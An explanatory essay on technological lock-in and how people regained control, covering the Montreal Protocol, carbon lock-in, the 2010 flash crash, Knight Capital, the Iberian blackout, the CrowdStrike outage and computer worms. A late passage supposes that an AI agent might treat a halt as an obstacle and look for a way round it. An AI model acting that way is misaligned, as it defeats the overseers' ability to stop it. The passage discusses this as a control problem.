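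The model also gives the cost of a late correction. If A has won under the first set of numbers and leads by 25, a subsidy of just over 0.5 per person is enough to bring those who prefer B back to it. If the lead is 200, the subsidy has to be more than 18, nearly twice the stand-alone value of B to the people who like it best. Arthur therefore warned that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not change a market that has locked in.

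Users may stay with a technology even when they all agree that another would be better. Suppose A has 1,000 users when a third technology, C, appears. C has a stand-alone value of 30 to everyone, and each additional user adds the same value as with A (r = 0.1). A user who prefers A now gets 10 from the technology itself and 100 from its network of users, for a total of 110. Switching to C would give that user about 30 if they switched alone and 130 if everyone switched together. The users are locked in because none of them gains by leaving alone, although all would gain by leaving together.

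People have replaced entrenched technologies by agreeing on a date to switch. In the 1880s most railways in the American South had rails five feet apart, about three inches wider than the usual distance in the North. The companies planned the change together, and over two days in 1886 their workers moved one rail inward on more than 11,000 miles of track. This was possible because there were few enough owners to reach an agreement and the old track needed only a small adjustment.

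Arthur's result depends on some strong assumptions. If extra users stop adding value after the first few thousand, two technologies can survive side by side. The basic model also assumes that nobody owns A or B. A company that owned C could give it away to the first few hundred users, accept the loss and charge later users. The main critics of lock-in based their case on possibilities like this.

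### Whether the typewriter keyboard was a mistake

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, whose history the economic historian Paul David told in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Early typewriters jammed when neighbouring type bars rose in quick succession, so the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce the problem. Later machines did not jam in the same way, but by then typists were learning to touch-type on QWERTY. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. August Dvorak patented a different layout in 1936. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which faster typing on Dvorak's layout recovered the cost of retraining within ten days, but almost nobody switched.

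Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy study was poorly designed, and that Dvorak had been the Navy's leading expert on such studies during the war. In a more careful test for the US government in 1956, Earle Strong retrained ten typists on the Dvorak keyboard. They needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed. When Strong gave them further practice alongside a group of QWERTY typists, the QWERTY group improved more. Later studies of hand movements found that the Dvorak keyboard had an advantage of a few per cent at most.

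This reply badly weakens QWERTY as an example of a market stuck with an inferior product, but it does not contradict David's explanation of how one layout came to dominate. There is a similar dispute about video recorders. IIASA's account repeats the common view that Betamax was technically better than VHS, the format that beat it. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that VHS tapes recorded for longer, and that buyers cared more about this.

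In a later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis divided *path dependence*, the influence of early events on later outcomes, into three degrees. Harmless path dependence leaves people no worse off. A country may drive on the left because of a forgotten custom, but driving on the right would be no better. Path dependence is regrettable when people chose sensibly given what they knew and later wish they had chosen differently. It is remediable when people knew at the time that they could reach a better outcome at a cost smaller than the gain, but did not. Only remediable path dependence is a market failure, and they think it is rare, because anyone who spots a better alternative can make money by helping people move to it.

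Their argument is convincing for keyboards, where the typist or employer who switches gets the benefit, but it does not work when the harm falls on other people. An entrepreneur cannot sell a cleaner atmosphere to individual customers, and so has little to gain from replacing a product that pollutes it.

The three degrees also describe a choice at the time people made it, so they do not settle whether it can be reversed later. In 1928, for example, the American engineer Thomas Midgley developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which had poisoned people when they leaked. CFCs were neither flammable nor poisonous, and nobody at the time had reason to suspect that they would damage the atmosphere. The choice to use them was regrettable in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, but half a century later governments found a way to reverse most of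 it.

### How countries phased out the chemicals that destroy ozone

By the 1970s people used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to restrict the chemicals, in September 1987.

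A small number of chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont had opposed regulation for years, but in 1986 it supported international limits, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the replacements, which were harder to make and more expensive, so a ban on CFCs would create a market for them.

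When countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, substitutes for CFCs existed for some uses but not for others. Makers of spray cans could use hydrocarbons or simple pumps, and many American ones had done so since the United States restricted CFC sprays in 1978. Electronics companies found that they could clean circuit boards with water, or solder them in a way that left nothing to clean. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. Companies had researched alternative fluids in the 1970s, then let the work lapse because nobody would pay more for them. DuPont estimated in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation guaranteed that people would buy them. By restricting CFCs, the treaty helped create that demand and so helped bring the substitutes to market.

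The Montreal Protocol originally required richer countries only to halve their CFC production and use by the end of the century. As evidence accumulated, governments replaced this with a complete phase-out by 1996 in richer countries and by 2010 in developing ones. They could do this partly because the treaty lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement. In Collingridge's terms the treaty was highly corrigible, because its members were able to correct its first targets, which were too weak, within a few years.

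Two other features of the treaty dealt with countries that might have stayed outside. Members agreed to stop trading the chemicals with non-members, and later to stop importing non-members' refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. Outside the treaty, an exporter of cars and appliances such as South Korea, which joined in 1992, would have lost more customers with each new member. The trade rules thus made membership more valuable as more countries joined (a positive r in Arthur's model), so the process that traps users in that model now favoured abandoning CFCs. The treaty also took effect only after countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no country had to act first on its own.

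Trade rules alone might have forced poorer countries to choose between exclusion and a bill they could not pay. In 1990 the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching. Richer countries contribute the money, and a committee with equal numbers of seats for both groups decides how to spend it. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains that UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the projects. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund had met their main objection. In its first three decades the fund approved about $4 billion in projects, which is little compared with the value of the industries it helped to convert.

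Every country has now joined the treaty. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves it, countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026.

### Control over production and the damage already done

The ozone layer recovers far more slowly than factories moved away from CFCs, because these gases stay in the air for decades. CFC-11, once common in foams, has an average lifetime of about 52 years, so roughly 38 per cent of any release is still in the atmosphere after 50 years. CFC-12, once the standard refrigerant, lasts about twice as long. No one has a practical way to remove either gas from the stratosphere.

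The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a review that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor every four years, gives the most recent full set of projected dates for the ozone layer's recovery. If countries keep to current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole.

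The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the long-term trend. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was one of the weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) measured a maximum loss of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles. The US atmospheric agency NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, the longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

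The 99.5 per cent figure also overstates control over production. Old insulation and landfills still leak the banned chemicals, as Axios notes in *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). Companies are also still allowed to make ozone-depleting substances as *feedstocks*, or raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators exempted this use because they assumed only about 0.5 per cent of the material would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, project that emissions will instead average 3.6 per cent of production through 2100 if nothing changes. According to a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration (IIR), this would delay the recovery of the ozone layer over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

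Some producers have violated the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Measurements from Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, where foam makers were using the banned gas because it was cheap. Chinese authorities raided factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. People regained control because monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Large parts of the world have no such stations, and at a meeting in Kigali in November 2026 the treaty's members again failed to agree on how to add them.

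The four tests of regained control therefore give mixed results for ozone. The harm continues, since the ozone layer is still thin and the extra radiation still causes some skin cancers. People have removed most of the cause, but the leaks and exemptions remain. Refrigerators kept working throughout the change, so service was not interrupted.

Governments have also passed the fourth test by changing course when their first replacements caused problems. Industry moved from CFCs to HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and then to HFCs, which do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs, and the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the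 Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The members could correct this second mistake quickly because they already had the trade rules, the fund and annual meetings.

### Why fossil fuels are harder to replace

Governments hoped to repeat this success with climate change but have made much slower progress. Gregory Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000) argues that the obstacle is a *techno-institutional complex*, in which fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions around them grow together and protect each other. In the United States, for example, the government spends fuel taxes on roads, and better roads encourage more driving, which brings in more fuel tax. Mechanics, motoring clubs and university departments of highway engineering come to depend on this cycle. Regulators traditionally allowed electricity companies a return on whatever they built, so the companies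 built more power stations and encouraged customers to use more power.

In Arthur's model, the only obstacle to replacing a technology is the benefit each user gets from others using it. In Unruh's account, laws and professions also keep the technology in use, so a cheaper alternative may fail even if every user wants it.

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few chemical companies, several of which also sold the substitutes | Thousands of companies, and many governments that depend on the revenue |
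| What has to change | The fluid in a refrigerator or the gas in a spray can | Power stations, engines and furnaces, and the networks that supply them |
| Countries that stay outside | Members refuse to trade the chemicals with them | Most trade continues as before |
| How long the damage lasts | Decades | Centuries or longer |

Replacing fossil fuels requires a larger change than replacing refrigerants did, and this difference probably matters most. A household that bought a new refrigerator in 1996 hardly noticed that it contained a different fluid. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and carbon dioxide is the main product of burning them, so a minor change to the fuel can't remove it. The sums of money are also larger. The Montreal Protocol's members agreed in Kigali on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, about half of it left over from earlier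 years, while the world invests trillions of dollars in energy every year.

Trade rules are easier to copy. Since 2026 the European Union has put a carbon price on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods, which reduces the advantage of making them in countries that don't charge for carbon emissions. But the charge covers a small part of world trade, and large exporters have objected to it. Refusing to trade with every country that burns coal would be far more expensive than refusing to buy CFCs, so threats to do so are hard to believe.

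Carbon lock-in has weakened since Unruh described it, partly because solar panels and batteries also have increasing returns, with manufacturers cutting costs as they produce more. Germany and other countries paid high prices for solar electricity in the 2000s, when it could not compete, and Chinese factories expanded to meet the demand. The price of panels then fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s. In Arthur's terms, governments subsidised early adopters of the alternative until it could compete without subsidies.

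Cheap solar panels do more to discourage people from building new coal plants than to make owners close old ones, because the cost of building the old ones is already spent. Dan Tong and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings then in use would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if they ran for their normal lifetimes. By the estimates of the time, emitting that much would leave the world with a less than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Owners can retire equipment early, but someone has to bear the loss. In 2020 Germany agreed to pay two companies €4.35 billion to close their brown-coal power stations by 2038.

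## Failures that spread faster than people can react

When an automated system goes wrong, people may have only seconds to respond, which is often less time than they need to notice the problem. They have still recovered from several such failures, mostly because someone had already prepared a way to halt or restart the system.

### An argument about fast machines

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but possibly only after it has finished its task. He therefore rejected the assumption, held by many people in the 1950s, that a machine stays under control because its makers can always step in.

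Wiener treated human action as feedback. People stop a machine because they see where it is heading, so a working off switch is useless to someone who does not yet know to press it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand up because they cannot sense the position of their limbs. If a machine handles information faster than its operators can follow, they may not know "until too late, when to turn it off". The delay can be long. In another example, a bottle factory runs at maximum output and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

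To show that machines can surprise their makers, Wiener pointed to a program that learned to play draughts and could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known program of this kind, published a refutation in the same journal four months later. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*), and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules that the programmer specified. Samuel held to this view for decades. In draft comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) accepted that computers had advanced far beyond what Wiener expected in the early 1950s, but called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and objected to blaming computers for human failings.

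Samuel was right that the behaviour of such machines comes from people. The programs in the cases below had no wants of their own and followed instructions that people had given them. Wiener's point about time still applies to them, because an instruction can do its damage before the person who wrote it sees the result.

Wiener overlooked the possibility of stopping a system without a person having to intervene. Engineers can build a *circuit breaker*, a rule or device set up in advance to halt a system automatically when it crosses a limit. On 6 May 2010, exactly fifty years after Wiener's article appeared, a circuit breaker interrupted one of the fastest falls in the history of the US stock market.

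### The flash crash of 2010

Share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because investors feared that Greece would not repay its debts. Many of these investors were trading the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By early afternoon, the total value of offers to buy E-Minis was less than half of what it had been that morning.

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated what happened next. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their joint report, which describes this sequence:

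1. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell this many contracts, but this time it took 20 minutes.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. These firms rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so they soon began selling too.
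3. Their trades increased the volume, and the fund company's program therefore sold faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 30,000, it sells 2,700, even though no new buyer has arrived.
4. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares in the same companies, which carried the fall into the stock market.
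5. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy fell to less than 1 per cent of their morning level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. CME Group, which owns the exchange, testified that the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second. Buyers came back during the pause, and the price then rose by more than 40 points.

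The timing of the recovery is good evidence that the pause caused it, though a single case can't prove it. The evidence is stronger because the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly. The same kind of order did little harm once there were enough buyers to absorb it.

Other pauses made things worse. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to stop after sudden price moves, so that staff could check for bad data or news of a disaster. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together they removed most of the buyers for some shares while orders to sell kept arriving. Some orders were filled at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that firms post only because they have to quote something, so a few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. A halt helps much less if it stops buyers while sellers keep trading,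 and CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in all markets.

Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m. The exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. Any such threshold is arbitrary, and people who had sold at half the earlier price had to accept the loss.

Within weeks the SEC and the exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. These would pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10 per cent within five minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

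How well a trading halt works depends on the limits chosen. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges began to halt all trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall, and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors hurried to sell before a halt could stop them. Trading ended early on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. The Chicago pause was so short that investors had little reason to sell ahead of it.

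### Knight Capital and the trades that stood

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had no comparable device on 1 August 2012. It had updated the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician did not copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. The old code on that server no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

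The SEC found that Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders in 45 minutes and bought or sold more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The system had also sent staff dozens of error messages before the market opened, but *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015) reports that the firm ignored them. In Wiener's terms, Knight had the information but did not recognise it as a reason to act.

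The first repair attempt made the problem worse. Engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the servers where it was working properly. They did not know that the fault was in the old code, which then ran on those servers as well.

Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute if the losses built up evenly. A device that cut the firm off from the market after one minute might have prevented nearly all of the loss. Market circuit breakers did little to limit it, because they respond to price moves and most of the affected shares did not move far enough. For the same reason, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. The firms on the other side of the remaining trades had done nothing wrong, so a general cancellation would have moved Knight's loss onto them.

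Investors rescued Knight within a week, and it merged with a competitor the following year. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million for inadequate safeguards. One lesson in WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* is that firms need controls to halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

### How engineers restart a power grid

A stock exchange can reopen a few seconds after a halt because its computers are still running. A power grid that has lost all power is much harder to restart, since most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any.

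Engineers begin with a *black start*, using one of the few stations that can start from their own batteries or diesel generators. Hydroelectric stations suit this well because they need little power to open the gates that let water turn the turbines. The station then supplies a nearby line, other power stations and some customers, which together form an *island*, a small grid that runs on its own.

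Operators enlarge the island in small steps because supply has to match demand at every moment. If they connect too many customers at once, the generators slow down and may shut off, collapsing the island. Before joining two islands, operators must *resynchronise* them, so that both have nearly the same voltage and frequency and their alternating currents rise and fall together. If the islands are out of step when operators connect them, the surge of current can damage equipment.

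Spain and Portugal had to do all of this after the blackout of 28 April 2025. A European expert panel found no single cause in its final report, which the grid operators' association ENTSO-E published in 2026. Voltage in Spain had been unstable that morning, and many wind and solar plants ran at fixed settings that did not help to hold it down. When voltage rose too high, generators disconnected to prevent damage, which raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. Both countries lost power at 12:33 Spanish time, about half a minute after the first large disconnection.

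The automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. They disconnected customers to balance the lost generation, but the original problem was high voltage, and lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltage. Like the private trading pauses of 2010, these defences were designed for a different kind of failure.

Spain could draw on neighbours that still had power. A line from France was live again at 12:44 and one from Morocco at 13:04, while Spanish hydroelectric stations re-energised separate parts of the grid. Portugal borders only Spain, so it had to rely at first on two black-start stations, which can start without outside power. After several failed attempts, these started at 16:11 and 17:26. The first line between the two countries came back at 18:36, and Portugal could then use Spanish power to speed up its recovery.

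Spain was using about 25 gigawatts when the blackout began. Its grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had restored nearly half of demand by about 11 p.m. and more than 99 per cent by 6 a.m. Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid at 12:22 a.m. and Spain at about 4 a.m. The delay led to deaths, including those of three family members killed by generator fumes in a house in Galicia.

### Why the CrowdStrike repair took days

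Each power station that restarts can help to start another, so a grid's recovery gathers speed. The CrowdStrike outage had no such advantage.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes software that looks for attacks on its customers' computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent a routine update to Windows computers. The update required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one.

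CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft. This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but it included many in airports, hospitals and banks. Most could not download the correction because they crashed again each time they started. Someone had to start each computer in a special mode, delete one file and restart it. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some companies had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too.

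How long these repairs take depends on how many people can do them. Suppose a company has 40,000 broken computers, each repair takes 15 minutes, and 100 technicians work ten hours a day. The job takes ten days, although the faulty update may have reached every machine within an hour.

CrowdStrike reported that 97 per cent of its Windows installations were online by 25 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. These figures include computers that never crashed, so technicians had repaired a smaller share of those that did. Services could also remain disrupted after the computers were working again. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up with all the changes.

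### What made recovery possible

| Test | Flash crash | Iberian blackout | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm has stopped | Within about half an hour, though trades below the cancellation threshold stood | By the next morning for nearly everyone | New crashes mostly stopped within hours, but broken machines stayed down for days |
| The cause is gone | Partly, since new rules limit sudden moves but fast trading continues | Partly, since changes to voltage control take years | Mostly, since updates now go out in stages |
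| The service works again | The same afternoon | In under a day | In about ten days for most users |
| People can set a new course | Regulators changed the trading rules within weeks | Spain changed its rules on voltage control within two months | Customers can now delay updates |

The second test has the weakest results, partly because investigators can disagree about the cause. The regulators' report on the flash crash focused on the fund company's order. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the next year. Slower selling programs would not have prevented such orders. In Spain, Red Eléctrica has kept more gas-fired stations running since the blackout to steady the voltage. This reduces the risk of another blackout, but customers pay for the extra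 fuel.

The recoveries succeeded partly because nothing opposed the repair. The faulty CrowdStrike file stayed in the folder where technicians knew to look for it, and a power line does not change its behaviour to stop engineers from fixing it. These systems had no will, as Samuel said of machines in general, and that made them easier to repair.

Those people also knew what state they were trying to restore. Traders could compare prices with those of a few minutes earlier, grid operators knew the right voltage and frequency, and a Windows computer worked once the file was deleted. Knight's engineers had no such reliable reference.

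Preparation explains much of the difference in speed. The Chicago exchange had written its halting rule before the crash, and both grid operators had restart plans and paid some power stations to be ready. Few of CrowdStrike's customers had planned for nearly all their computers failing at once. Microsoft has since added a way for administrators to remotely repair Windows machines that cannot start. The failed attempts in Portugal showed that plans also need practice.

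### How far this applies to AI agents

AI agents, which use tools, accounts and other software to carry out tasks over many steps, can fail in similar ways. The two Amazon booksellers' repricing programs formed a loop that nobody had planned, and agents that negotiate, buy and write code for one another could form many more. If thousands of agents run on the same model, they may also make the same mistake at once, much as computers that received the same update failed together.

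Researchers have proposed circuit breakers for AI agents, but the limits that trigger a halt are harder to choose than they were for the Chicago exchange, which had to watch the price and trading of one contract in one place. Agents send messages, make payments and change files at many different companies, and there is no single number to monitor for signs that they are getting out of control. Halting only some of them could also repeat the mistake of 2010, for example if the agents that check payments stop while those that make them continue.

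A company that runs its own model can often return to a known good version. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and restored the previous version within days. It could do this without access to users' computers because the model ran on servers that OpenAI could change centrally. But restoring a model does not reverse what its agents have already done. Payments may have gone to people who acted in good faith, like the firms that traded with Knight. If agents have been editing a company's records for weeks, restoring an old backup will also erase legitimate work from those weeks, so the company needs a log that shows which changes to undo.

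The absence of opposition from the system is the condition least likely to hold for today's agents. Samuel could say that a machine's apparent intentions came from rules its programmer had specified, but developers train today's agents on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. An agent with a task to finish may treat a halt as an obstacle and look for a way round it. The fund company's selling program could not have done that, because it could only sell.

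## Software that cannot be recalled once it is copied

The program that sold futures during the flash crash ran on one company's computers, so the company could have switched it off. Nobody can do that with a program that has copies on thousands of machines belonging to different people. Each copy works without the others, so deleting one leaves the rest running. If the program also copies itself, the remaining copies can soon replace the deleted one.

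A *worm* is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. People have tried to remove worms since the 1980s, with mixed results. AI models that anyone can download are harder to remove, because the people who hold the copies want to keep them.

### Why clean-up has to outpace spread

A simple model from the study of epidemics shows why deleting copies may achieve little. If N computers are vulnerable to a worm and I of them are infected, the number of infected computers changes each day by

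βI(1 − I/N) − γI

Here β is the number of computers that one infected machine would infect per day if all the others were clean. The equation includes (1 − I/N), the share of machines that are clean, because copies sent to infected machines have no effect. The clean-up rate, γ, is the fraction of infected machines that people clean each day. The worm can infect a cleaned machine again.

Suppose β = 0.2 and γ = 0.05. While infections are rare, they grow by about 15 per cent a day and double in less than five days. Growth slows as the worm runs out of clean machines, and it stops when new infections equal clean-ups:

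β(1 − I/N) = γ, so I/N = 1 − γ/β = 1 − 0.05/0.2 = 0.75

The share of machines infected therefore stays at three-quarters indefinitely, even though people clean one in 20 of the infected machines every day. If people cleaned them twice as fast, half of all machines would still be infected. The worm dies out only if γ is greater than β.

A single enormous clean-up does not help either if the two rates stay the same. With a million vulnerable machines, 750,000 would be infected. If people cleaned all but one of them in a day and the last copy kept spreading, the number of infections would return to half its earlier level in about three months.

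People can also make machines immune, usually by installing a patch that closes the flaw the worm uses. If a fraction v of the machines is immune, the infected share settles at 1 − v − γ/β. In this example, patching 60 per cent of the machines leaves 15 per cent infected, and patching more than 75 per cent ends the outbreak. Immune machines stay immune after the campaign ends, whereas deletion has to continue for as long as any copy is spreading.

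### A worm that spread in minutes

The Slammer worm spread too fast for people to stop it by cleaning infected machines. It appeared on 25 January 2003 and used a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched the year before. Moore, Paxson and colleagues' *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) found that it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. Their first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), gave an initial doubling time of 8.5 seconds. At that rate, people would have had to clean each machine within about 12 seconds of infection, on average, to keep the number of infected machines from growing.

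The Slammer worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply from its target, so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to open a connection to each target and wait for a reply, and its numbers doubled every 37 minutes. Within about three minutes of Slammer's release, infected machines were sending more than 55 million copies a second. Slammer contained no instructions to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and emergency call staff in Bellevue, Washington, could not use their data-entry terminals.

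Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the Slammer worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that carried little else. Blocking it relieved the congestion, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms must be automatic. They also warned that a worm could stop sending copies after 10 minutes and lie dormant, in which case the owners of many infected machines might never find out.

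The Slammer worm existed only in a machine's working memory, so restarting the machine removed it. But without the patch, the machine could be reinfected within minutes.

### How defenders cut off Conficker

Conficker spread more slowly than Slammer but was much harder to remove. It began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw. By January about 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch. A second version also spread through USB drives and weak passwords, so it could infect even patched computers. The worm turned off Windows updates and blocked access to security companies' websites. Estimates of its peak size range from five million to 15 million computers.

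Each computer infected with the Conficker worm calculated a list of 250 web addresses every day and checked them for new instructions. The worm's author could command all the computers by registering just one of these addresses. Researchers worked out the formula, which let them calculate the lists in advance. Microsoft, security companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet addresses then formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the addresses before the author could use them. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes this work based on interviews with 15 members.

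The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other domains. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the managers of those domains to help, and it blocked all the addresses on 1 April 2009, when the new version first used them. But in March it had missed three addresses on the old lists, and the author had used such gaps to move nearly a million computers to the new version. That version could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another. A week after the block, the author used this route to install fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought for $50 to $100 each.

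The defenders had to block every address every day, because a single mistake could let the author regain control of the computers. The group nevertheless considers it a success that the author never regained control of most of them. Members are less sure why no large attack followed. The publicity may have scared the author off, or the author may never have planned an attack.

The blocking had to continue indefinitely because millions of computers stayed infected. Members worked unpaid on nights and weekends, and several described burnout. Some national domain registries later stopped cooperating. The lists sometimes included addresses owned by legitimate businesses. Southwest Airlines had to redirect one of its addresses before millions of infected computers tried to connect to it.

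The group could not use the addresses it held to send the worm a command to delete itself. Conficker's author had protected the instructions with encryption, so the infected computers rejected commands from anyone else.

### Six years of cleaning up

The group's servers logged every infected computer that contacted them, an arrangement known as a *sinkhole*. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses the logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare clean-up in 62 countries. The worm's author had abandoned it early on, so the later decline in infections mostly reflects what computer owners and internet providers did.

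One computer can appear in such logs under many network addresses. German providers typically changed a customer's address every 24 hours, while Dutch customers could keep theirs for months, so a weekly count would have exaggerated the number of infected German computers. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted addresses by the hour and divided the counts by the number of broadband subscribers. For each country they then fitted a curve that rises, levels off and then declines at a constant percentage rate. They had also tried standard epidemic models, but in some countries different combinations of spread and clean-up fitted the data equally well. So although the model above can explain why a clean-up stalls, the logs do not give reliable values of β and γ for Conficker.

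After the peak, infections in the median country fell by 37 per cent a year, so about half remained after 18 months. The decline was about 23 per cent a year in the slowest countries and more than 50 per cent in the fastest. Nearly a million computers were still infected after six years.

Germany, Japan and several other countries had set up national centres that told internet providers which customers were infected and helped those customers clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections fell faster in these countries (p = 0.54). Because the comparison covers only a few of these countries, it could have missed a modest effect. Staff at the German centre also said that much of Germany's response to Conficker came before the centre opened. Still, the centres clearly did not produce the large improvement their founders wanted. Providers may have ignored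 a worm that nobody was commanding. Two North American providers also reported that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

The study explains the size of the Conficker outbreak better than the speed of the worm's removal. Countries where people replaced Windows XP and Vista faster tended to get rid of Conficker faster, but the link was weak. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than use of those versions of Windows, which suggests that owners of infected computers were less likely than others to upgrade.

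Software piracy and the development of a country's information technology together explained 78 per cent of the variation in peak height between countries, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable their software. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommend that updates install by default, even on unlicensed copies, since this protects and cleans computers whose owners do nothing.

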